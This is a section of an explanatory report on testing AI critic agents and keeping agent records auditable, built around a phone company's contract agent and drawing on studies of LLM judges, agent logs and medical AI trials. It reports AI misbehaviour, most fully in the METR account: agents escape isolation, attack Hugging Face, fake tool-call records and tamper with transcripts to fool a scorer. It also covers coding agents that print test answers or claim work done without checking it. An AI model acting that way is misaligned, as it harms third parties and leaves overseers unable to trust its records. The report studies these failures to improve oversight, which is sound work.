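With a plain justification, the judges rejected fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. Signal detection theory offers a way to tell whether they had become worse at telling the two apart or just more willing to accept. It assumes that each answer makes a noisy impression on the judge, who accepts it if the impression clears a bar. The measure d′ is the distance between the typical impressions that right and wrong answers make, and c is the height of the bar:

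d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and lower rates become negative. Using the average rates in the table:

- With no explanation, z(0.424) = −0.192 and z(0.233) = −0.729, so d′ = 0.54 and c = −0.46.
- With a plain justification, z(0.297) = −0.533 and z(0.126) = −1.146, so d′ = 0.61 and c = −0.84.

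Cai and colleagues calculated the changes separately for each judge and then averaged them. The judges' bar (c) fell substantially, by 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.50. Their ability to discriminate (d′) barely changed, rising by 0.04 with an interval from −0.16 to +0.26, so the true change could easily be zero.

Such a shift can make a critic look better while it lets more mistakes through. Suppose a critic with the average rates in the table reviews 1,000 contract changes, 50 of which are bad. Without explanations, it approves 29 of the bad changes and rejects 221 of the good ones, so its accuracy is 75%. With plain justifications, it approves 35 bad changes but rejects only 120 good ones, and its accuracy rises to about 85%. A critic that approved everything would be 95% accurate. The company should therefore look separately at the rejection rates for good and bad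 changes and ignore overall accuracy.

The results with irrelevant text show that the judges read what they receive. They were much harsher when the reasoning concerned a different image, but about as harsh on right answers as on wrong ones. By the same formula, d′ was 0.56, about the same as with no explanation. The judges seem to have responded more to whether the text supported the answer than to whether the answer was right.

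### How far the JUPE results apply

The average combines very different results. The eight open models, all with 32 billion parameters or fewer, rejected 46% of wrong answers without an explanation and 25% with a plain justification. The average for the six commercial models fell only from 37% to 36%. That change was small partly because two models' rates rose, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 61.5% to 67.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%, while the other four fell by 4 to 8 points.

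Of the two exceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted its threshold for accepting answers about as much with a real explanation as with generic filler, so the content seems to have had little effect. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it also improved with filler, which suggests that the explanations themselves were not the whole reason. On another set of images, Luna rejected fewer wrong answers when it was given explanations. A company could reasonably prefer a strong commercial model as its critic, but it can't assume that such a model will reject wrong answers as often once it reads explanations for them. Gemini 3 Flash was the best of all 14 models at answering the questions itself, and its rejection rate for wrong answers still fell from 40.6% to 33.0%.

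Persuasive arguments led judges to accept more wrong answers, even on questions the judges usually answered correctly. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers when shown them alone and 77% when a persuasive argument was included.

Judges rejected fewer wrong answers when the explanation also pointed to evidence. In a further test with 12 judges, the average rejection rate for wrong answers was 73.0% without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain justification. It dropped to 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named. The object was there, but that didn't make the answer right. An explanation of a contract change that cites a real log entry could have the same effect. The critic might check that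 the entry exists without checking that it belongs to the right line.

Cai and colleagues tried five extra instructions on ten of the judges. Telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers raised rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and telling it to work out its own answer first raised it by 13%, compared with giving it persuasive explanations and no extra instruction. But the effects varied widely. The conservative instruction raised one model's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 1.0, so an instruction like this has to be tested on the particular model that will act as judge.

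Each of these judges gave one verdict on one answer about an image, and none was overseeing an agent. Most experiments also ran with the judges' reasoning at the lowest available setting. A critic with access to the billing system and more time to reason could check the customer's usage itself, which ought to help. But the record of a long run contains much more plausible text than a justification of 80 to 100 words. The JUPE figures are a useful warning about what to test, but they don't estimate how a contract critic would perform.

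### AI judges and people compared

People are also inclined to accept an explained answer, so the company needs to know whether explanations mislead a critic more easily than the clerk it replaces. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) showed the same explanations to people and 17 language models. They took 100 everyday questions, such as where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and chose one right and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer and another against it. The people and models then rated how plausible the answers were, from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely").

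A supporting argument raised the models' average rating of wrong answers by 0.82 to 1.03 points, about twice the increase among people (0.45 to 0.47 points). But people rated right answers lower after reading an argument for them, perhaps because a case for something obvious made them doubt it, while the models rated them higher. The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers therefore shrank by 0.7 to 0.9 points for people and 0.4 to 0.8 for the models, so the models did no worse by this measure.

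The comparison is imperfect, since the ratings that people gave without arguments came from an earlier study and the language models are now old. Everyday plausibility is also a matter of degree, while a customer either has two lines or doesn't. The experiment found one fairly simple way to reduce the effect, which was to show the models the arguments for and against together. Their ratings of wrong answers then rose by only 0.16 to 0.30 points, but their ratings of right answers fell by 0.32 to 0.60. The phone company could have a second model write the case against each change, but it should expect that model to reject more good changes.

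### Explanations that judges give for their own verdicts

A critic agent usually gives reasons for its verdict, and those reasons may be no more faithful than the explanation it is judging. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether irrelevant labels changed judges' verdicts and reasons. The judges were five small open models, which compared pairs of summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have been better.

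The judges saw each pair of summaries under several conditions. In some, the summaries had no labels. In others, labels attributed a summary, correctly or not, to a language model or an older kind of program, or a summary carried an official-looking badge that meant nothing. In the last condition, the judge gave a verdict with the labels swapped and then learned the true ones.

When the judges were asked for a direct verdict without labels, they almost never called a tie. They chose a winner between two versions of the same content and gave reasons for the choice. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after learning the true labels. Asking them to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly reduced these changes, and it made the judges more susceptible to padded or confident-sounding summaries.

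A stricter procedure worked better. The judge first writes notes with quotations from the texts, without giving a verdict. It then scores the summaries from those notes alone and can't revise them. Judges using this procedure recognised 82% to 94% of the equal pairs as ties and changed their verdicts after the labels came out in only 5% to 22% of cases.

The experiments tested only models of seven to nine billion parameters on one task, judging summaries, and the paper reports no confidence intervals. The experiments also didn't include a condition in which the judge got a second chance without new labels, so part of the 76% to 85% may be a willingness to change any verdict when asked again. Tapwal and colleagues also report that the judges rewrote their explanations heavily even when their verdicts stayed the same. But under the paper's formula, the reported distances would make the old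 and new explanations nearly opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe of two explanations for the same verdict.

The procedure is still worth copying. The phone company's critic could look up the customer's lines, usage and travel and record what it finds before it sees the contract agent's explanation, then judge the change against that record. In the two-line case, it would have a good chance of recording the mother's own data use before anything suggested that her use was low.

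### Mistakes that models share

A critic is most useful when it notices what the contract agent missed. If both agents run on the same model, or on models with similar training, they may misread a bill in the same way.

The JUPE results offer weak evidence of this, although Cai and colleagues did not design the study to test for it. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and was also one of the judges. With no explanation attached, it rejected only 17.7% of the wrong answers it had produced in good faith, the lowest rate of any judge. It rejected 80.3% of the wrong answers it had written on purpose. Some of the difference must come from the questions, because the deliberate errors were on easy questions, where every judge did better. But the three OpenAI judges also rejected fewer of GPT-5.4 mini's honest mistakes than the three Gemini judges did, an average of 27% compared with 48%. The OpenAI judges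 weren't simply more lenient, since they also rejected slightly more of the right answers.

The Gemini models scored higher on the questions, so they may just be better at questions about images. Separating skill from shared mistakes would require each model to both answer the questions and judge the other models' answers. Palta and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern. OpenAI's models were more sensitive overall than other companies' models to arguments written by GPT-4o, and the researchers suspect a preference for text from the same model family. But for wrong answers with a supporting argument, the difference was only about 0.1 points, so the evidence for shared mistakes is suggestive at best.

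It is worth taking seriously anyway, because the cost could be high. Suppose the company uses two critics, each of which misses 30% of bad changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same bad change in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. If their mistakes have a correlation ρ, the rate is

0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7

With ρ = 0.5, this is 19.5%, more than twice as many. With ρ = 1, it is 30%, and the second critic adds nothing. Adding more critics from the same family could therefore be expensive while catching very little that the first critic missed.

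### A qualification test for a critic agent

The company could test a critic before relying on it, much as it would test a new member of staff. It would need a set of past contract changes for which a tariff specialist has already decided whether each was right. Suppose it collects 200 good changes and 200 bad ones. Half of the bad changes are real mistakes by the contract agent, and an engineer planted the rest. The critic judges every change several times, in separate sessions so that it can't refer back to its earlier verdicts. These results are invented:

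| What the critic sees | Agent's own mistakes rejected (of 100) | Planted mistakes rejected (of 100) | Good changes rejected (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change and account records | 62 | 88 | 20 |
| The same, with the agent's explanation | 45 | 80 | 8 |
| The same, with a false note of specialist approval | 31 | 74 | 6 |

This critic should fail the test. It is much worse at finding the contract agent's real mistakes than planted ones, the explanations make it more lenient, and a meaningless note makes it more lenient still. If the company had tested it only with planted mistakes and the usual explanations, it would have seen a rate of 80% and probably been satisfied. With 100 cases, a rate near 45% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the company would need more cases to detect small effects.

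Several features of the test follow from the experiments above.

The critic should be blinded to which agent proposed a change, how confident that agent was and whether anyone has approved it. Some cases should carry false or meaningless labels, as in the experiments by Tapwal and colleagues, to measure how much such cues would affect the critic's judgment if the blinding failed.

The company needs to test the critic both with and without explanations to tell whether they help it or only make it more lenient. If the critic does better without them, the simplest remedy is to have it reach a verdict before reading the explanation.

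The false explanations have to be about the right customer and sound plausible. Sanchez and Yu include random explanations among the negative controls they suggest for human experts, but these would be too easy for an AI agent to detect. The JUPE judges readily rejected reasoning about the wrong image but still accepted plausible justifications of wrong answers.

The company also wants to know whether the critic can recognise an unfaithful explanation of a good change. The company can test this with cases where it knows the cause, such as those where a planted note from the sales team altered the agent's choice. One explanation mentions the note, and another cites low data use. The critic should have the results of replaying the case with and without the note, because the wording alone doesn't reveal which explanation is true. If the critic can tell them apart without those results, the two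 sets of explanations probably differ in style, and the engineer needs to rewrite them.

**Held-out cases.** Engineers will adjust the critic's instructions until it passes, so the final test needs cases they haven't seen. Singh and colleagues suggest running such tests through an interface that hides the questions and expected answers from the agent trying to improve its score. The company would also have to replace cases as they become familiar.

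To be independent of the contract agent, the critic should run on a different developer's model if possible and look up the account itself instead of relying on data the agent passes on. Models from different developers can make the same mistakes, so the company should still measure how often the critic rejects the contract agent's own mistakes.

The company should set the pass mark before it sees the results, based on how much harm a missed bad change would do. It should repeat the test when either model changes, since even a better reader can change the result, as the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 did. Passing would qualify the critic to judge only the kinds of contract change in the test, so it would not be qualified to judge refunds if the company later lets the contract agent issue them.

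### The case for critic agents and the objections to it

The best argument for critic agents is that they can check everything. Singh and colleagues put more than 38,000 questions to AI readers in their experiments, at a cost that individual researchers could afford. AI readers are also consistent, while people tire, as Anthropic's paid testers did. When Singh and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.03.

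Even a poor critic can be useful as a filter. At the average JUPE rates with plain justifications, it would reject about 135 of the 1,000 changes, which a clerk could review in four and a half hours at two minutes each. Those 135 would include only 15 of the 50 bad changes, but in the earlier calculation a clerk who reviewed all 1,000 caught about seven. The clerk would also miss some of the 15, so the filter's advantage is smaller than the difference between 15 and seven.

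But consistency has a disadvantage. Ten tired clerks make different mistakes, and a complaint about one of them may lead to a correction. A critic that misreads one account with two lines will probably misread all such accounts, and its consistent verdicts will make it look reliable. Repeating the test can't show whether those verdicts are correct. That requires comparing them with the right answers, which have to come from outside the two agents, so the company needs the specialist more than it needs the clerk's approval.

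The contract agent may also learn to satisfy the critic. If engineers keep the versions of the agent whose changes the critic approves most often, they will favour convincing explanations as well as good changes. The coding agents in Singh and colleagues' experiments printed test answers under similar pressure, despite an instruction not to. The company can reduce the risk by keeping the critic's verdicts out of the contract agent's training and prompt revisions. The specialist could also check a random sample of approved changes every month, because the critic will not report the problem if the agent has learned to satisfy it.

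## Keeping records and messages between agents readable

The specialist who checks a sample of approved changes every month was not there when the agents made them, so she depends on the records, as a complaints handler or the regulator would. When a clerk still approved each change, somebody might have remembered an odd case, but without the clerk, anything missing from the records is probably lost.

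### What to record for each action

An investigator needs the time of every action and six other things. For the customer whose agent looked up her son's line, the entries would look like this:

| Record | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The customer's request and the company rules that applied | What was the agent supposed to do? |
| Agent and version | The contract agent, with the versions of its model and instructions | Could today's agent make this mistake? |
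| Evidence available | The son's data use, with his line number | What did the agent have to go on? |
| Tool call | A request to move the mother's line to a small plan | What did the agent try to do? |
| Result | The billing system's confirmation | Did the change happen? |
| Handover | The message to the checking agent and its reply | Who relied on what? |

The result needs to be recorded separately from the tool call because a call can fail. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026), a study of one developer's work with a coding agent, found that 40 of the agent's 3,548 requests to edit a file never succeeded. A log of requests alone would show all 40 edits as done. At the phone company, a mistake like that could mean telling a customer that her plan had changed when it hadn't.

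### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed example of investigators relying on agents' records is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

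Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They could follow a plan from one agent to the next by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts didn't give a time for each action, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock.

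Their work shows how a record can be complete, unaltered or understandable without being all three.

A **complete** record contains everything relevant that happened. Checking for completeness requires a source outside the record, because a missing entry may leave no visible gap. METR picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It found the exact action for 93, traced another six only to an agent in the collection, and couldn't trace the last one. The 95% confidence interval for the 93% figure is about 86% to 97%.

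An earlier version of this test led OpenAI to supply a much fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI had first supplied about 285, and the investigators could find the author of only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI's own, larger check suggested that those transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. The investigators did not learn that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts until they had the fuller set.

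The phone company could pick 100 contract changes from its billing system and look for each one in the agents' log. Even if it found all 100, up to about 3% of changes could still be missing from the log.

**Unaltered.** Nobody has changed an unaltered record since its entries were written. A common safeguard is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data does. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

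hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous code, ∥ joins the two, and H is the hash function. If somebody edits entry 500, its code and all the codes after it no longer match. Khan and K S changed one entry in the middle of a log of 42,398 events, and their program detected it. The phone company can run this test too. It should also keep a copy of the latest code where the agents can't reach it, since anyone able to rewrite the whole log could recalculate every code.

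A hash chain doesn't help if an entry was false from the start. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which some tool calls or their results were fake. Software outside an agent normally writes these transcripts, but these agents had interfered with the software that carried out their commands. The investigators found only small and obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler fakes. To catch a fake entry, the company would have to compare the agents' log with a record that the agents can't touch, such as the billing system's own list of changes.

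**Understandable.** The name "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and METR's investigators first thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned it was an agent's name. The phone company can test for this kind of misreading by giving the records of 20 runs to someone who wasn't involved and asking questions with known answers, such as which line the agent looked up. It should score the answers, not just ask whether the record seemed clear.

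### Inferring the agents' motives

METR concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers to their tasks. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents had already worked out how to produce the codes that would prove success. But they believed that OpenAI's scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code they had obtained improperly, when in fact it did not check transcripts.

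Investigators with only a log of actions would have seen agents searching another company's servers, but not the false belief that explains why. The investigators found that belief in the agents' reasoning and messages. They also had evidence from the agents' actions, which matters because an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached a decision. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, most of them about making a cheat look legitimate.

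The investigators then had an AI agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag their apparent reasons. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
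| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts don't clearly separate the first two reasons. When the AI agent had to choose one primary motive for each transcript, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications in detail and considers the two motives hard to tell apart, because an agent might read other runs to learn about the scorer. The best evidence for METR's conclusion is probably that the agents had little use for stolen answers.

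METR could count the messages directly, so that figure is more certain than the estimate of 700 attackers, which came from an AI classifier. METR's negative findings are the least certain. It found no agent that tried to alert a human and only rare signs of agents trying to deceive people, but its searches could have missed stronger cases.

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and the same model ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third did not make clear that a malicious code submission with a harmless-looking label was deceptive. The phone company would run a similar risk if it used the contract agent's model to review the agent's logs.

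OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. One commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* still considered the terms far too restrictive and wanted a neutral body with full access and editorial independence. The investigation also did not cover how training led to the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

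### Messages that mean the same to both agents

The third tier of TRUST requires words to keep their meaning as they pass between people from different professions. Messages between agents need this too. METR noticed that agents often seemed to understand messages that were too short for an outsider to follow, perhaps because they ran on similar models and had similar tasks. But these similarities did not prevent every misunderstanding. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and treated their silence as consent. Another received a signed message and considered checking the signature, but acted without doing so. It then reported that it had "SIGNED" authorization, which a reader could easily take to mean that somebody had checked the signature.

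The phone company could have this problem with the word "verified". Suppose its contract agent must simulate a customer's next bill before passing a change to a second agent, which applies it. The customer now pays £30 a month, and the agent drafts a move to an £18 plan. The simulation adds £23 in roaming charges, so the draft fails the test because the new bill would be £41, higher than the current one.

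The contract agent's instructions tell it to mark a change "verified" once it has run the simulation. The second agent's instructions tell it to apply verified changes. Both agents do as instructed, but the customer pays £11 more because the first agent used "verified" to mean that the simulation had run, and the second took it to mean that the change had passed.

A check at the handover can catch this. The contract agent's message must identify the draft and the log entry for its simulation. A short program then reads that entry and lets the change through only if:

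- the simulation passed;
- it ran after the last edit to the draft;
- it covered everything that the draft would change.

These conditions closely follow Khan and K S's proposed definition of a verified task. The first would stop the £41 bill. If the agent then switched the draft to another plan without repeating the simulation, the second would stop the changed draft. The program should take the outcome from the simulation's own log entry, because the agent could write "passed" incorrectly, just as it could write "verified" incorrectly.

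The company can also test whether a message is clear. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest measuring how much an agent's performance improves after it receives information from another. Suppose that 70 of 100 drafts passed the simulation, 20 failed and 10 never went through it. The second agent has to say which ones passed:

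| What the second agent receives | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it assumes that every draft passed | 70 |
| The word "verified" on every simulated draft | 80 |
| The outcome of each simulation | 100 |

The word improves the score by 10 points, but the second agent still accepts all 20 failed drafts, so the company needs to examine the errors as well as the improvement.

### How often a coding agent checked its work

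Khan and K S propose Soei, a system that treats an agent's statement that it has finished as a claim that needs independent evidence. They tested a prototype on 45 sessions from the first author's computer, recorded between April and October 2026 with one coding product. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human request to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes, and the prototype labelled 224 of these (25.1%) as ending without any check after the last edit.

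The first author then inspected 30 episodes with each label and agreed with 25 of the "unverified" labels and 29 of the "verified" ones. This allows a correction for the prototype's mistakes:

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

The first product is the share of episodes that the prototype correctly labelled unverified, and the second is the share it wrongly labelled verified. The estimate is that 23.4% of episodes (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%) ended with code that the agent had changed but not checked. The agent also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files for them. For 186 of these (57.8%), it made no check between editing the files and marking the item complete.

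The result depends heavily on what counts as a check. An early version of the prototype gave 42.1%, partly because it missed some of the informal ways the agent tried out its code. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the agent's checks. The developer may also have tested some of the code by hand, which the transcripts wouldn't show. On the other hand, the prototype counts even a failed check as verification, so the share of episodes without a passing check may be higher. The study covered only one developer and one product, so it's unclear from this study how common the problem is elsewhere. In every episode, though, a person was at least there at the end to catch it.

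Soei has two other layers that would help an investigator. One of them, lineage, traces which session produced a file and which later session used it. The prototype linked 24 pairs of sessions this way, typically with 8.8 days between writing the file and reusing it. A simpler rule, which looks for a session that starts within ten minutes of another ending, found only six of those pairs. The comparison favours lineage, because lineage was used to find the 24 pairs. The prototype also identified files by location, so it could wrongly link two sessions if something else had overwritten the file in between. Still, an agent at the phone company could easily write a faulty price table that another agent uses a week later, and timing alone wouldn't connect the two sessions.

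The other layer, replay, rebuilds the history from the log. Two replays gave identical results, so two investigators with the same log and software should see the same history. Unlike the replays used to find a decisive step, this kind doesn't run the agent again, so it can't show what the agent would have done under other conditions.

### Using records to assign responsibility

The provenance of a result is a record of where it came from and who or what contributed to it. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can properly assign responsibility for an agent's harm without it. Several components can each pass their own safety review and still cause harm together, and then each company involved can blame another. Hu, Huang and colleagues want provenance that measures each party's contribution, lets others trace that contribution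 through the run, and is available soon enough for somebody to step in.

They define the contribution of party p to a harm ω in a run τ as

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where τ₋ₚ is the run without p's relevant decisions. Suppose an outside supplier gives the phone company a faulty price list. In repeated replays, the agent chooses a bad plan 60% of the time with the faulty list and 10% with a correct one, so the supplier's contribution is 0.5. Under the proposal, the supplier's responsibility is in proportion to that number if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it couldn't. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring.

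The formula works poorly when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose the price list is wrong, the agent also looks up the wrong line, and either mistake alone would certainly have led to the bad plan. Removing one mistake leaves the probability of harm at 100%, so κ is zero for both parties. Hu and colleagues describe κ as a theoretical anchor that nobody can observe directly, and it seems right to use it that way. An investigator can use replays as evidence about responsibility without assigning responsibility by the formula alone.

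Their claim that provenance is necessary also seems too strong. A rule that made the phone company liable for everything its agents do would settle who pays the customer, even if nobody could tell which component failed. The company would still need provenance to recover the cost from the supplier or to prevent the next bad change.

The case for having provenance early is stronger. By 8 July, three days before the main attack on Hugging Face, the OpenAI agents were using their message board to share ways to cheat. On 20 July, OpenAI collected the copy of the board that METR studied, which was too late to prevent the attack but could help explain it.

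### Objections to detailed records

**Volume.** Agents may produce more records than anyone can read, though storing them seems manageable, at least for text. Khan and K S fitted more than five months of one developer's agent activity into 15 MB, a fifth of the size of the raw transcripts. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and its analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages that people had to make sense of. The phone company can limit the reading by reviewing only some of its runs. Soei's log is small because it leaves out the content of messages and files, but METR couldn't have inferred the agents' motives from such a log, so the company would also need to keep some content.

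Keeping the content also creates a privacy risk. Khan and K S found text resembling passwords or access tokens in 1,326 raw records from 16 of the 45 sessions, often because the agent had repeated a secret or put it in a command. Their prototype's log contained no such text. The phone company's records would also include customers' travel and family arrangements. A password filter would not remove these details.

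A reasonable compromise is to keep a short log for years and store the full content separately, encrypted and accessible only for a specific investigation. The company could delete the content when the period for complaints ends. It would then be unable to fully explain some problems discovered later, but that may be acceptable to avoid keeping everyone's conversations indefinitely.

An agent may produce a misleading record if it expects to be judged by that record. The July incident supports this concern. At least 20% of the agents in METR's collection showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and a looser count put the share at about 50%. In the cases METR saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer that the agents expected to read the transcripts.

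They showed no such interest in disguising their written reasoning. METR suspects, but isn't sure, that this is because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. If so, the phone company should not reward the contract agent for how good its log looks. The company would still need to compare the log with the billing system, because an agent can wrongly believe that its log affects its score, as the OpenAI agents did.

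## Setting the trials an agent must pass before it runs unattended

Good records help the phone company explain a bad contract change after a customer complains. Before it drops the approval step, the company also needs to know how often bad changes will happen. Its old test doesn't show this because it measured how the agent and the clerk did together. The two upper tiers of TRUST cover whether an interpretation method works in new settings and whether its findings survive a test set up in advance. Sanchez and Yu drew on the iterative random forest (iRF) for both, so the iRF experiments are a good guide to what passing these tiers can establish.

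### Gene interactions that held up in the laboratory

iRF trains a forest of decision trees several times, each time favouring the features that mattered most in the previous round, then looks for features that keep occurring together on the same branches. In a study of fruit-fly embryos, it ranked 20 pairs of interacting factors highest, and published experiments supported 80% of them. Sanchez and Yu count this towards tier 5, although a comparison with earlier experiments is not a prospective test.

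*Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) looked for genes that jointly affect the mass of the heart's left ventricle. The study used scans and genetic data from 29,661 people, narrowed about 15 million genetic variants to 1,405, and trained a version of iRF (iterative random forests) to distinguish people with high ventricular mass from people with low ventricular mass. The model was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. From this weak model, the researchers extracted three interactions, all involving a gene called CCDC141.

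In *Towards reliable experimental recommendations of gene-gene interactions*, Tang describes how the team showed its cardiologists a top-ranked list of genes and interactions alongside two decoys, one list ranked in the middle and one chosen at random. The cardiologists picked the top-ranked list, which they had a one-in-three chance of doing by guessing.

The researchers then silenced genes in human heart cells and measured the cells' size. In healthy cells, silencing CCDC141 alone had no effect, silencing IGF1R alone reduced the median size by 6.6%, and silencing both reduced it by 9.3%. The extra 2.7 points are the interaction. In diseased cells, the separate reductions were 3.2% and 5.3%, and the joint reduction was their sum, 8.5%. Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant interaction in both types of cell, but these medians don't show one in the diseased cells.

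Sanchez and Yu say the laboratory confirmed four of five suggested "gene and gene-gene interactions". Tang's list of the five targets has three single genes and two pairs, so at most two of the confirmed results were interactions. Tang also describes two of the single genes as already well known to affect cell size. Even at face value, four successes in five give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 28% to over 99%.

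The evidence on transfer is also limited. Wang and colleagues studied only people of White British ancestry and had no second group to repeat the analysis in. In simulations from *Iterative Random Forests to detect predictive and stable high-order interactions* (2017), iRF perfectly recovered a rule that required two features together but missed one that required exactly one of the two, probably because neither feature was informative by itself. Anyone using iRF needs to know about this limitation, and tier 4 asks for this kind of statement about where a method works.

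### Why a confirmed hypothesis doesn't show that an agent is safe

The heart study succeeded with a model that was wrong almost half the time because nobody acted on its individual predictions. The researchers took a few of its most stable patterns to the laboratory, where a wrong one would have wasted some experiments. An unattended agent has to handle every request, not just its best cases, and its mistakes reach customers directly.

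A confirmed interaction also shows only that the interaction exists, while the phone company needs to know the agent's fault rate. If correcting the agent's neglect of foreign travel reduces complaints, the explanations have succeeded, but the company still doesn't know how many other faults remain. Sanchez and Yu say that moving from an explanation to a real experiment carries "a strong implicit endorsement for deployment". This seems reasonable for a method that suggests experiments, but an agent needs a trial of its own actions.

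### US rules for software without a human reader

Medical regulators already have experience with such trials. A US law of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be exempt, software must meet all four of these conditions:

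- It does not analyse medical images or signals from medical equipment.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a test result.
- It supports a professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The last condition requires a real opportunity to review. FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this condition, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time. The law firm Covington points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

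The "basis" of a recommendation includes more than the reasons for one answer. The FDA guidance recommends describing the data behind the software, the results of clinical studies, and any missing or unexpected data about the patient. The phone company's clerks saw only the facts that weighed most in each choice and had no figures on how often the agent was wrong for similar customers, so they probably could not review its advice independently even when they approved every change.

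Some software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if a doctor can independently check its results, but software that analyses medical images is not. The eye test that FDA authorised in 2018 would therefore have been a device even if a clinician had read the images. Because no clinician would, the trial had to show how well the system performed on its own.

### The 2018 trial of an autonomous eye test

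IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that led to its authorisation, the first for an autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes IDx-DR.

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten primary-care sites. The developers locked the system before the trial began. Existing clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Specialist photographers took separate, more detailed images, which an outside reading centre graded as the reference. The researchers also set advance targets for the system to detect more than 85% of people with disease beyond a mild stage (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of those without it (specificity).

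Complete results were available for 819 people:

| Reference result | System detected disease | System did not |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198) | 173 | 25 |
| No or mild disease (621) | 65 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Both beat their targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so true sensitivity could be below the 85% target. A company setting its own pass mark should decide whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval must meet it.

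The table leaves out 40 people who had no complete reference grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that sensitivity would have been 80.7% if the system had been wrong about all of them. It also leaves out another 33 people whose photographs the system rejected as too poor to judge, ten of whom had the disease. If those ten count as misses, the system detected 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. The phone company must likewise decide whether to count requests that its agent hands to a person as failures. Handing over a request is much safer than making a bad change, but if handovers don't count as failures, an agent that hands over every difficult request could look nearly perfect.

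An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a stricter reference standard, lower-quality photographs and less selective recruitment. A similar drop seems likely when a contract agent moves from a benchmark to real customers.

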